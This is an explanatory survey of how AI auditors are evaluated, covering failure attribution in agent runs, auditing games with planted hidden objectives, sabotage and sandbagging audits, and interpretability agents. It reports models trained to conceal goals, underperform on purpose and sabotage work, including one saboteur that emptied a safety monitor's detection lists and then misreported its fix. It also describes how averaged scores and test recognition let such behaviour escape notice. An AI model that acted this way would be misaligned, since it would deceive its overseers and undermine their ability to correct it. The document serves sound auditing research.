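Nine codebases are enough to show that these auditors miss some sabotages, but too few to measure an auditor's accuracy precisely. If the auditor judged nine honest and nine sabotaged codebases once each, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.77 at roughly 0.55 to 0.99. With two sabotaged versions of every codebase, the interval would still be about 0.59 to 0.95, even treating the two versions as unrelated. The gap between Gemini's 0.77 and the human auditors' 0.68 is well within this uncertainty.

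Fix rates are no more certain. Even with 18 independent sabotages, a rate of 42% would have an interval of about 19% to 65%. Running each auditor many times would reduce the effect of chance in single runs, but it wouldn't make the nine codebases more typical of machine-learning research. The developers describe the benchmark as small and exploratory.

### Runs already known to have failed

People who build AI agents often know that a run failed, because the program crashed or the answer was wrong, and want to know which step to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating the search for that step. They released Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, each labeled with the agent and step responsible.

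A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps adjusted to the correction. If a run has several, the earliest one counts. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12 an agent retrieved a table of films, at step 16 another agent overlooked one film while comparing the rankings, and at step 19 the team reported five films instead of six. The decisive error is the oversight at step 16.

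Because Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs, an auditor tested on Who&When never has to decide whether anything went wrong. In half of their tests, they also supplied the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to solve. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known failure, comparing the task with the failed final output to work out what the agents should have done. This is reasonable for debugging, where a developer has that information, but unrealistic for covert sabotage, where an auditor must first notice that a run needs investigating.

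Specificity is the share of innocent cases that a detector correctly clears. Nobody can calculate it on Who&When, because the benchmark has no innocent cases. A method that always names a step would wrongly flag one in every successful run, and testing it on Who&When could not reveal this.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* used a language model, Mistral-24B, to judge 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed and 64 had succeeded. The model called 99% of them failures. Tested on the failed runs alone, it would have looked close to perfect, but it also called most of the successful runs failures. Ranking the runs by the model's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than guessing.

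Successful runs are also hard to clear, because many of them contain errors. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for local errors, such as a failed tool call or a made-up detail, in 1,828 runs by teams of agents. They found at least one in 75.2% of the failed runs and in 54.3% of the successful ones, where the agents had usually corrected the error, worked around it or been lucky. A detector that flagged every run with a local error would therefore have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of only 46%. If 20% of runs failed, about a quarter of its flags would be right, compared with 20% if it flagged runs at random. An AI model found the errors, and human checks suggest that it missed some, so the true shares may be higher.

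Who&When Pro, a later and much larger dataset, was built by inserting an error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the ones that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The original runs could in principle serve as matched innocent cases, but the benchmark scores auditors only on the failed versions.

### How to read a location score

Random guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, but only 1% on a test that asks for the location of the one correct step in a run of a hundred. A score of 53% would be nearly worthless on the yes-or-no test and very good on the location test, so a score means little without the score expected from guessing.

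In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that a random guess would name the right step 19.1% of the time on Who&When's short runs and 4.2% on its long ones. GPT-4o, given a whole short run without the correct answer, named the right step only 13.5% of the time. Asking it about one step at a time helped, but its best result on long runs was still 8.8%.

Newer systems do much better. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, traces how each step uses information from earlier ones to separate the source of an error from its consequences. Its best version identified the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 43.5% for the strongest of the seven other methods tested with the same model. On the longest runs, which had 33 to 130 steps, its accuracy was 17.2%. Random guessing would get at most 3% on these runs, but a developer who trusted DeFA on them would still look in the wrong place about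 five times out of six.

One way to compare tests with different guessing scores is to ask how far a detector has moved from guessing toward perfection:

skill = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

Zhang and colleagues' two figures for random guessing average about 14% over the 184 runs. That gives DeFA a skill of about 45%, equivalent to an accuracy of about 72% on a balanced yes-or-no test.

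DeFA first draws up a set of candidate steps and then chooses one. Deng and colleagues report that the labeled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs. DeFA chose correctly in about 63% of those runs. More of its misses came from choosing the wrong candidate (about 30% of all runs) than from leaving the labeled step out of the set (about 17%).

Current models can do nearly as well without a special method, at least on short runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the right step in 52% of short runs, which average 9 steps. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 was best with 39%, ahead of the newer Opus 5 with 36%. The two probably differ by a single run, because all the long-run percentages are multiples of 1/28. Zhao,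 Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 repeatedly on 126 of the short runs, and they were right 45% to 50% of the time.

Always naming the last step can be more accurate than picking a step at random. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of those failures, the agent gave up too early and no single action had ruined the run, so the step labeled as the cause was the point where it gave up, which is usually at the end. When the researchers replayed the customer-service runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and on the confirmed failures the rule did about as well as chance. They recommend subtracting the score of the best position-only rule from every method's result.

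The best rule varies between datasets. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-based method separately on each dataset. The table below shows their results. The Who&When column covers the same 126 short runs that Zhao and colleagues used.

| | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant | Who&When, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Inserted | Natural | Natural |
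| Average steps per run | 6 | 27 | 9 |
| Random step | 31.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| First step | 34.8% | 5.5% | 15.9% |
| Last step | 29.1% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |

RecordRoute's results look far better on inserted errors than on natural ones. Part of the difference comes from Who&When Pro's shorter runs, which leave fewer steps to choose from, and its much larger training set. But inserted errors can also be easy to recognize.

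### Inserted errors that give themselves away

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a basic word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It therefore cannot detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent claiming to have found a book that an earlier step showed was missing. On 311 Who&When Pro runs from a text-game agent, the classifier identified the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8% of runs. The inserted errors evidently contained recognizable wording.

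The same runs had another accidental clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so a detector could find the error by picking the last step with reasoning. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the two models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. A high score on the original benchmark therefore could not show whether a model had learned to debug or only to find where the reasoning stopped.

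The mix of inserted and natural errors can also affect which auditor looks better. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao's classifier and GPT-4.1 each named the right turn in 82 of 163 failures. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). They tied because about two-thirds of the failures were inserted, the proportion at which the two leads cancel out. GPT-4.1 looks like the better choice for a buyer who expects natural failures, although the inserted and natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap.

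### Failures with more than one cause

Location scores treat each failed run as having one right answer. The three experts who labeled Who&When were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes, depending on what the analyst thinks the agents should have done, and asks auditors to give a set of steps with reasons instead of a single step.

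Replay experiments give this argument some support. Huang and colleagues replaced local errors that had not decided the outcome on their own, then let the agents continue. In one set of mathematics and general-knowledge runs, this rescued 42% of the failures, compared with 1% when the agents continued from the same point without a repair. So a step that nobody would have labeled as decisive could still be a good place to intervene. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the repairs, and some may have helped by adding a stronger model's reasoning rather than by undoing the error.

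If several answers are defensible, exact-step accuracy understates how useful an auditor is. Counting near misses as correct can partly correct for this. DeFA's accuracy rises from 52.7% to 71.7% if answers within three steps count, but guessing also gets easier. In a nine-step run, an auditor that always named the fifth step would be within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers.

### The right verdict with the wrong cause

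ASMR-Bench scores detection and location on the same cases, but research on failed runs often tests them on different datasets. Zhao and colleagues test detection on coding and customer-service runs and location on Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single signal for both tasks, based on how much a model's training raised the probability of each action. The signal distinguished failed customer-service runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87, and the paper tests its ability to find the faulty step on Who&When. Neither design can show how often an auditor that correctly flags a run also identifies the right step.

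Multiplying an auditor's two scores doesn't establish how often it both flags a failed run and names the right step. Suppose it flags 80% of failed runs and can name the right step in 53% of all failed runs. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would do both in about 42% of failed runs. The true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 53%, depending on how much the two sets of runs overlap.

In an invented example, an auditor reviews 100 failed and 100 successful runs, each with 100 steps. It flags 85 of the failed runs and 15 of the successful ones. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.85. The auditor also names a step in every run it flags. It names the correct step in 25 of the 85 flagged runs that failed, and a later symptom in the other 60. If an agent misreads a price at step 30, the auditor might name step 90, where the total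 doesn't add up.

| Result among 100 flagged runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed run, right step | 25 |
| Failed run, wrong step | 60 |
| Successful run | 15 |

Ordinary scoring counts the first two rows as successes, but scoring that requires the right location, which radiologists use for lesions, would count only the first.

The 60 wrong locations do no harm for some purposes. A company needs only the verdict if it discards flagged work and runs the task again, or if it wants to know whether a new version of its agent fails more often. A reviewer who reads every flagged run from the beginning may find the misread price without help.

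The wrong locations matter much more if people act on the named step. A reviewer who checks only step 90 may find correct arithmetic applied to a wrong number and close the alert. If that happened in all 60 runs, the auditor and reviewer together would catch 25% of failures instead of 85%. A system that restores the agent's work to its state just before step 90 would keep the mistake from step 30. If the named step were too early, the system would discard some good work but also remove the mistake. If a developer penalizes the named steps in training, 75 of the 100 penalties would fall on steps that didn't cause a failure. In research code, if an auditor correctly reports sabotage but proposes the wrong repair, the researchers still can't trust their result or fix it.

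Correctly locating an error also makes later work easier. Duan and colleagues had a classifier identify the type of error from either the one step their method selected or the full run. The classifier's diagnosis was fully correct (agent, step and type of error) in 77.5% of runs when it saw only the selected step, and in 69.3% when it saw the full run. Narrowing the input this way is fair because the system found the step itself.

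Estimates of where agent runs went wrong can be useful when combined across many runs, even if they are often wrong individually. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve written instructions for spreadsheet agents, whose accuracy was on average 9 percentage points higher than with instructions improved through the usual failure analysis. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak early methods correctly identified which member of an agent team caused the most failures overall. Scattered errors tend to cancel out in such totals, but an auditor that consistently mistakes late symptoms for causes would keep sending developers to the wrong part of the system.

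## Audits of models with planted behaviors

A failed agent run leaves a record of what the agent did, but an auditor checking a new model for a hidden goal may have no such record. The auditor then has to draw the goal out in conversation, search the training data for it, or look for signs of it in the model's activations. Testing auditors on ordinary models is hard because nobody has a complete list of those models' hidden goals. Researchers therefore train a known fault, called a planted behavior, into a model and measure how often auditors find it.

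Many of these tests are auditing games. A red team trains the model to have a fault and keeps the fault secret. A blue team investigates the model and submits a report, which the red team grades against what it planted.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described one of the first such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The fault involved reward models, which imitate human ratings and provide the scores used in much chatbot training. The red team trained a model on fictional documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The red team also trained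 it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

Four blue teams investigated the model with different kinds of access.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Same, without one interpretability tool | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million text sequences they received. Finding them took real searching, but the documents stated the key facts plainly, which the training data behind an accidental fault might not do. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these plain statements may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data.

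The quickest solution also depended partly on the instructions, which told teams to look for concerning behaviors. One researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret, to see which features were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors." One of these features was related to errors in reward models, and it led to the documents within 90 minutes. All four teams investigated the same faulty model, so the game could not measure how often they would have wrongly reported a problem in a model without one.

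### Anthropic's 2025 agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic described three auditing agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*.

| Agent | What it had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Uncover the hidden objective from the game above | 13% of runs, 42% with pooling |
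| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behavior that researchers named | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Bring out unnamed behaviors in many conversations | 7 of 10 behaviors |

The investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis. To counter this, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time. But combining findings helps only if the outer agent can pick the right answer out of several wrong ones.

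The investigator's 13% success rate and the evaluation agent's 88% do not show how much naming the behavior helps an auditor, because the two agents had different jobs and worked on different models. The investigator had to explain one model's concealed objective. The evaluation agent was given a behavior and had to write a test that would distinguish models with it from models without it. Some of the evaluation agent's models may have had much more obvious faults. Most of its failures came from a few subtle or rare behaviors.

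The success rates expected from guessing also differ. A guess would rarely identify the hidden objective, but a test that measured nothing would pass half the time if passing only required the model with the behavior to score higher than a model without it. A controlled comparison would give the same agent the same mixture of models with and without planted behaviors in two rounds, tell it which behavior to look for in only one round, and ask for a verdict on each model in both.

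Testing for a named behavior is useful in its own right, since a developer may want to know how sycophantic each new model is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released Bloom, a tool that measures how often a specified behavior occurs and how severe it is. They contrast this with open-ended auditing.

The red-teaming agent's seven successes required a person to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. The investigator's 13% and 42% may be somewhat high because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the investigator, though the company took steps to avoid tailoring it to that game.

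### AuditBench's 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigator on 56 models with 14 different planted behaviors. These included flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and writing programs that pass impossible tests by having the expected answers built in.

Each behavior appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To plant a behavior, they trained a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. Before the secrecy training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. The stronger type of secrecy training, which penalizes confessions, reduced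 these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It could always chat with the model it was investigating. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or the ability to write the opening words of the model's reply. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to at most ten guesses. A second AI model, which knew the true behavior, counted the audit as a success if any guess described it. The full experiment had 16 runs for each model and configuration, or 11,648 audits in total.

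In the results published in March 2026, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of audits with chat alone and in over 50% with the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some models trained with the stronger secrecy method would answer a question and then invent the user's next message. They traced this to faulty training data, retrained the affected models, and reran the experiments. In the revised paper, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three best tools.

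The three best tools each use another AI model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and collect the audited model's responses. The most successful one gives the audited model the start of a document, such as an internal memo, to continue outside the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The averages depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviors. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and all four groups are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. It would have scored about 85% on a benchmark with only document-trained models. This is the same effect as spectrum bias in medicine. On the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger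 secrecy method, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor could submit the same ten common faults for every model without examining the models. If that list covered 3 of the 14 behaviors, the auditor would succeed in 21% of audits. The scores of 35.5% and 58.0% would be easier to interpret alongside the score of an auditor with no access to the models.

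### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the outputs one at a time. The judge was given a description of the planted behavior and asked to assess whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know what the behavior was. Some tools that regularly produced useful clues by this measure did not help the investigator find the behavior. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

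One model was trained to build expected answers into its programs. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature related to input and output formats in competitive programming, which is an obvious clue to anyone who already knows the planted behavior. The investigators who saw it asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for built-in answers. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

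The judge therefore has more help than a code auditor who is given the faulty function, because it knows both where to look and what the fault is. Its instructions tell it to reject clues that a busy auditor would probably overlook, but it is hard to tell how obvious a clue is once you know what it means.

Investigators also failed to use good tools. They never called the document-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts. In the earlier stage formula, this counts as never examining the right place, while misreading a clue counts as examining the right place but failing to recognize the fault.

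Other tools distracted investigators from methods that would have worked. In one configuration, investigators who read summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Investigators with the summaries succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those with chat alone. However, the Petri scenarios were mostly about sabotage, and their designers had not intended them to cover behaviors like flattery.

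Another tool adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest. Models adjusted this way often confessed to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

Some tools helped investigators find behaviors they would otherwise have missed. In one group of models, investigators with chat alone identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, they identified it in 8, because its features pointed to regulation and the investigators then asked about policy.

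Testing a tool in isolation makes sense while developers are building it, since thousands of full audits would cost too much. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools using quick tests of this kind on 12 of the 56 models. The full results include those 12 models, so they may slightly favor the tuned tools. Isolated tests can't replace a full audit for choosing an auditor. A better investigator might close much of the gap, and so might a better version of the tool, as the automatic prompts did for document continuation.

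A second isolated test helps show where the loss occurs. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives all of a tool's output, without the answer, and makes ten guesses. It doesn't have to decide when to use the tool, but it still has to interpret the output. If a tool does well with the informed judge but badly on this test, the main problem is probably interpretation. If it does well on both but the full investigator fails, the investigator is probably using it too little or getting distracted.

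### What an audit without clean models leaves out

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behavior, and the investigator knows this from its instructions. Reminders during the audit repeat that there is a specific behavior to find and tell the investigator to keep searching. The instructions also encourage it to submit close to ten findings if the evidence supports that many. The success rates therefore measure only how often the investigator finds a behavior that is certain to be there. They don't measure how often it would report a planted behavior in a clean model, or whether it would ever report finding nothing.

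Suppose an investigator audits 100 models, five of which have a hidden behavior, and submits ten guesses for each model. At AuditBench's best success rate, the investigator would find about three of the five behaviors, so only about 3 of the 1,000 guesses (0.3%) would be correct. An investigator told that most models have no hidden behavior would presumably submit fewer guesses, but AuditBench provides no way to estimate how many.

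Testing on clean models would also help to distinguish between tools. A false confession wastes the investigator's time if the model is faulty, but it could lead to a false accusation if the model is clean. The honesty adjustment might therefore be even more harmful in practice than expected from its 22.3% success rate.

All the main AuditBench models are modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an obvious candidate for a clean case in the original. They measured how often it displayed each of the 14 behaviors. The original has oddities of its own, so some of an investigator's findings about it would be real. But comparing audits of the original with audits of the modified models would still show how much of each report came from the planted behavior.

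### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include clean models. They started with an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's code and projects. They trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The two models without sabotage training were the internal version itself and a model given extra training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow.

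Petri then tested all five models with the settings Anthropic would use in a pre-release audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 sets of starting instructions. It scored and summarized each transcript and wrote an overall report. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97%, and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur. An auditor who knows that three of five models are saboteurs has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing all five correctly, since there are ten ways to choose the three. If the auditor doesn't know how many are saboteurs, there are 32 possible answers, and the chance falls to 1 in 32.

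Five models are too few to estimate an auditor's accuracy. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The transcripts are much better evidence that Bowman did not simply get lucky. In one, a saboteur was supposed to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of phrases the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then told the user it had solved a memory problem. Another saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

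Without Bowman, Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one whose training examples contained the most blatant sabotage. Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always identified the other two models' sabotage, but the overall report omitted it, and these models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. In the stage formula, this failure occurred at the reporting stage, after Petri had examined the right place and identified the fault.

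Averaging scores can hide the evidence. Suppose 20 of a saboteur's 2,000 transcripts contain overt sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for concern, while the rest average 3. The saboteur's average is 3.06, barely above a benign model's 3.00. But a person who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts may see nothing but sabotage. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading high-scoring transcripts.

Treutlein and colleagues remark that it would have been "trivial" to find all the saboteurs from their scores if the benign models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released ones. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower for misalignment than any of the five models in the game. If both benign models had scored that low, a threshold just above their scores would have separated them from the saboteurs without human help. Petri's sensitivity would have risen from one in three to three in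 three, even though the saboteurs and their transcripts would have been the same.

That result would have been misleading, because the internal version of Claude had a raised misalignment score before any sabotage training. A threshold that separated the saboteurs from the released model would also have flagged the harmless internal version. The benign models in the game were useful hard negatives because they shared the saboteurs' general erratic behavior but did not sabotage anything.

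The audit was still easier than a search for an unknown fault. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, while an auditor of a real new model would have to consider many other problems. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior from auditors, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to observe it. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would be convincing.

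### The sandbagging audit

The UK AI Security Institute had run a harder blind test a month earlier. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing worse on tests than it could. A sandbagging model might seem too weak to be dangerous and so not be given the safeguards it needs.

The red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The researchers could prove the ability was there by supplying the password and watching the score rise. The red team also prepared three benign models and gave two of them odd but harmless habits to try to provoke false alarms. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also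 train the models.

The table below shows the blue team's overall estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team did | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to underperform on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking tests and overuse double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it only to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options | 92% | 92% |
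| Maple | Trained it only to switch languages sometimes | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small benign model to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and no more than 50% for a benign one. By that standard, the blue team got only Oak right in phase one and only Cedar and Maple in phase two. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so phase one doesn't prove that the team's methods were worse than guessing. The estimates may be more extreme than the team's real beliefs because the rules rewarded confidence.

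In phase one, the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model's answers, so its mistakes looked like those of a less capable model. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing. Because the extra layers made Yew look like a larger model, the blue team expected more of it and treated its ordinary weaknesses as suspicious.

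The blue team correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging, but was partly wrong about which tests were affected. It estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tests, where it did underperform, but a 92% chance for a set of reasoning tests, where it did not. A score based only on the overall verdict does not reflect this mistake.

The most effective method in phase two was to train a model on one correct answer to a test and see how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply. But Baobab, a benign model, also gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, which helped convince the team that it was sandbagging. Training was more reliable at restoring hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. The team ran out of time to try the method on Yew or on Oak's hacking tests. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected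 both verdicts, though the analysts already knew the correct verdicts.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier practice game. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, raised moderate suspicion about the other, and accused none of the three benign ones. But the benign models had no distracting habits, and one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. The practice results alone would have made the blue team look far more accurate than it was against more carefully designed models.

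In games with several models, auditors often have the advantage of comparing the suspects with one another. This game also barred the blue team from using comparisons among its five suspects as evidence, though the team could compare each one with a single trusted reference model. In practice, an auditor may have only one new model to judge, and so cannot pick the most suspicious of five.

### Planted faults as stand-ins for natural ones

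The main advantage of planting faults is that researchers know they are there and can count the ones an auditor misses. Anthropic's 2025 agents also found behaviors that nobody had planted during the audit of its Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift toward what the company called "spiritual bliss." But without a full list of the models' natural faults, Anthropic couldn't calculate what share the agents had found.

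Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because planting usually involves a short burst of training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, some of them trained by other researchers, that had been taught to hold false beliefs, give bad advice, conceal a word or prefer cats. The training left clear traces in the models' activations, which can help an auditor work out the subject of the training. A fault that grew gradually out of many different kinds of training might leave no such trace.

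The way a behavior was planted can also help methods that work through conversation. In AuditBench, one of the best tools has a model write messages as if it were the user. A model trained to praise Anthropic researchers wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed investigators whom to impersonate. It had learned to write these messages from the conversations used to plant the behavior. With this tool, investigators found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker secrecy training. A model that had come to favor Anthropic in some other way might not write such messages.

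Planting can also make a fault harder to find. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its objective secret, which may be unrealistic. The password-locked models in the sandbagging audit had learned directly when to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a model that deceived its testers on its own initiative would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and that this reasoning might expose it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that training may remove the locks more easily than it would remove real sandbagging.

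These differences do not all bias results in the same direction, so no fixed correction works for results on planted faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research finding that interpretability results on models with planted faults depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method. It proposes judging these models on several criteria, including whether their activations and written reasoning look natural. AuditBench instead uses four combinations of training methods, which at least shows when an auditing tool works on only some of the combinations.

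None of these variations represents a model that behaves well because it has recognized the audit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures to make its test scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognize them as tests. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognize audits, but suggest doing so in future games. A saboteur that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might produce no incriminating transcripts for a human auditor to find.

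## Interpretability agents given the relevant components

Whatever makes a model commit sabotage must be somewhere inside it, even if its transcripts show no sign of sabotage. This is one reason researchers study models' internals. The work is slow, and some researchers now give it to interpretability agents.

A language model processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP block. At each word, an attention head gives weights to the earlier words and copies information from the words with the highest weights. The MLP block then transforms the information collected at that word. GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in total.

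The best-known circuit (a set of connected parts that carries out one task) completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom threw a ball to" with the name that appears only once. In the published account, some attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others steer attention away from "Tom", and "name mover" heads copy "Anna" to the end of the sentence.

Circuit analysis first finds the parts of a model that matter for a task (localization), then works out what each part does (explanation). Researchers often use activation patching for both stages. They replace a part's output with its output on a different prompt and see how the model's answer changes.

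### Explaining six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. They gave it one component of a circuit at a time, along with 20 example prompts and the word position to examine. The agent could request activation patching, see which earlier words an attention head gave weight to, look up the position of each word, and use the logit lens, which shows which next words a component's output would favor. In each round it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

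The researchers compared the results with six published analyses. A second model, GPT-5, read each explanation and chose the closest match among the experts' descriptions of the groups in that circuit. This produced three scores:

- The share of parts whose own explanation GPT-5 matched to the right expert group.
- The same share using the explanations of the agent's groups, averaged over groups.
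- The share of parts that the agent grouped as the experts had, under the most favorable pairing of its groups with theirs. This score ignores the explanations and needs no judge.

The agent scored fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation, without letting it run anything further. Either choosing its own experiments did not help the agent much on these tasks, or the scoring could not detect the benefit.

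### How much the test supplies

For the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the agent received 18 of the model's 144 heads, all of which belonged to the circuit. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose 18 heads, and a random choice would include two or three of the right ones on average. The agent didn't have to find the relevant heads or recognize irrelevant ones. A simple way to test whether it can do this would be to add some heads from outside the circuit and ask it which ones matter.

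An agent that is given the relevant components has few possible answers to choose from. The experts sorted the 18 heads into six groups, so matching an explanation to a group at random would be right about 17% of the time. The last column below gives the first score for an agent that ran no experiments and described every component as a member of the largest group, assuming the judge made no mistakes.

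| Task | Model | Parts supplied | Groups | Score for naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Name completion | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
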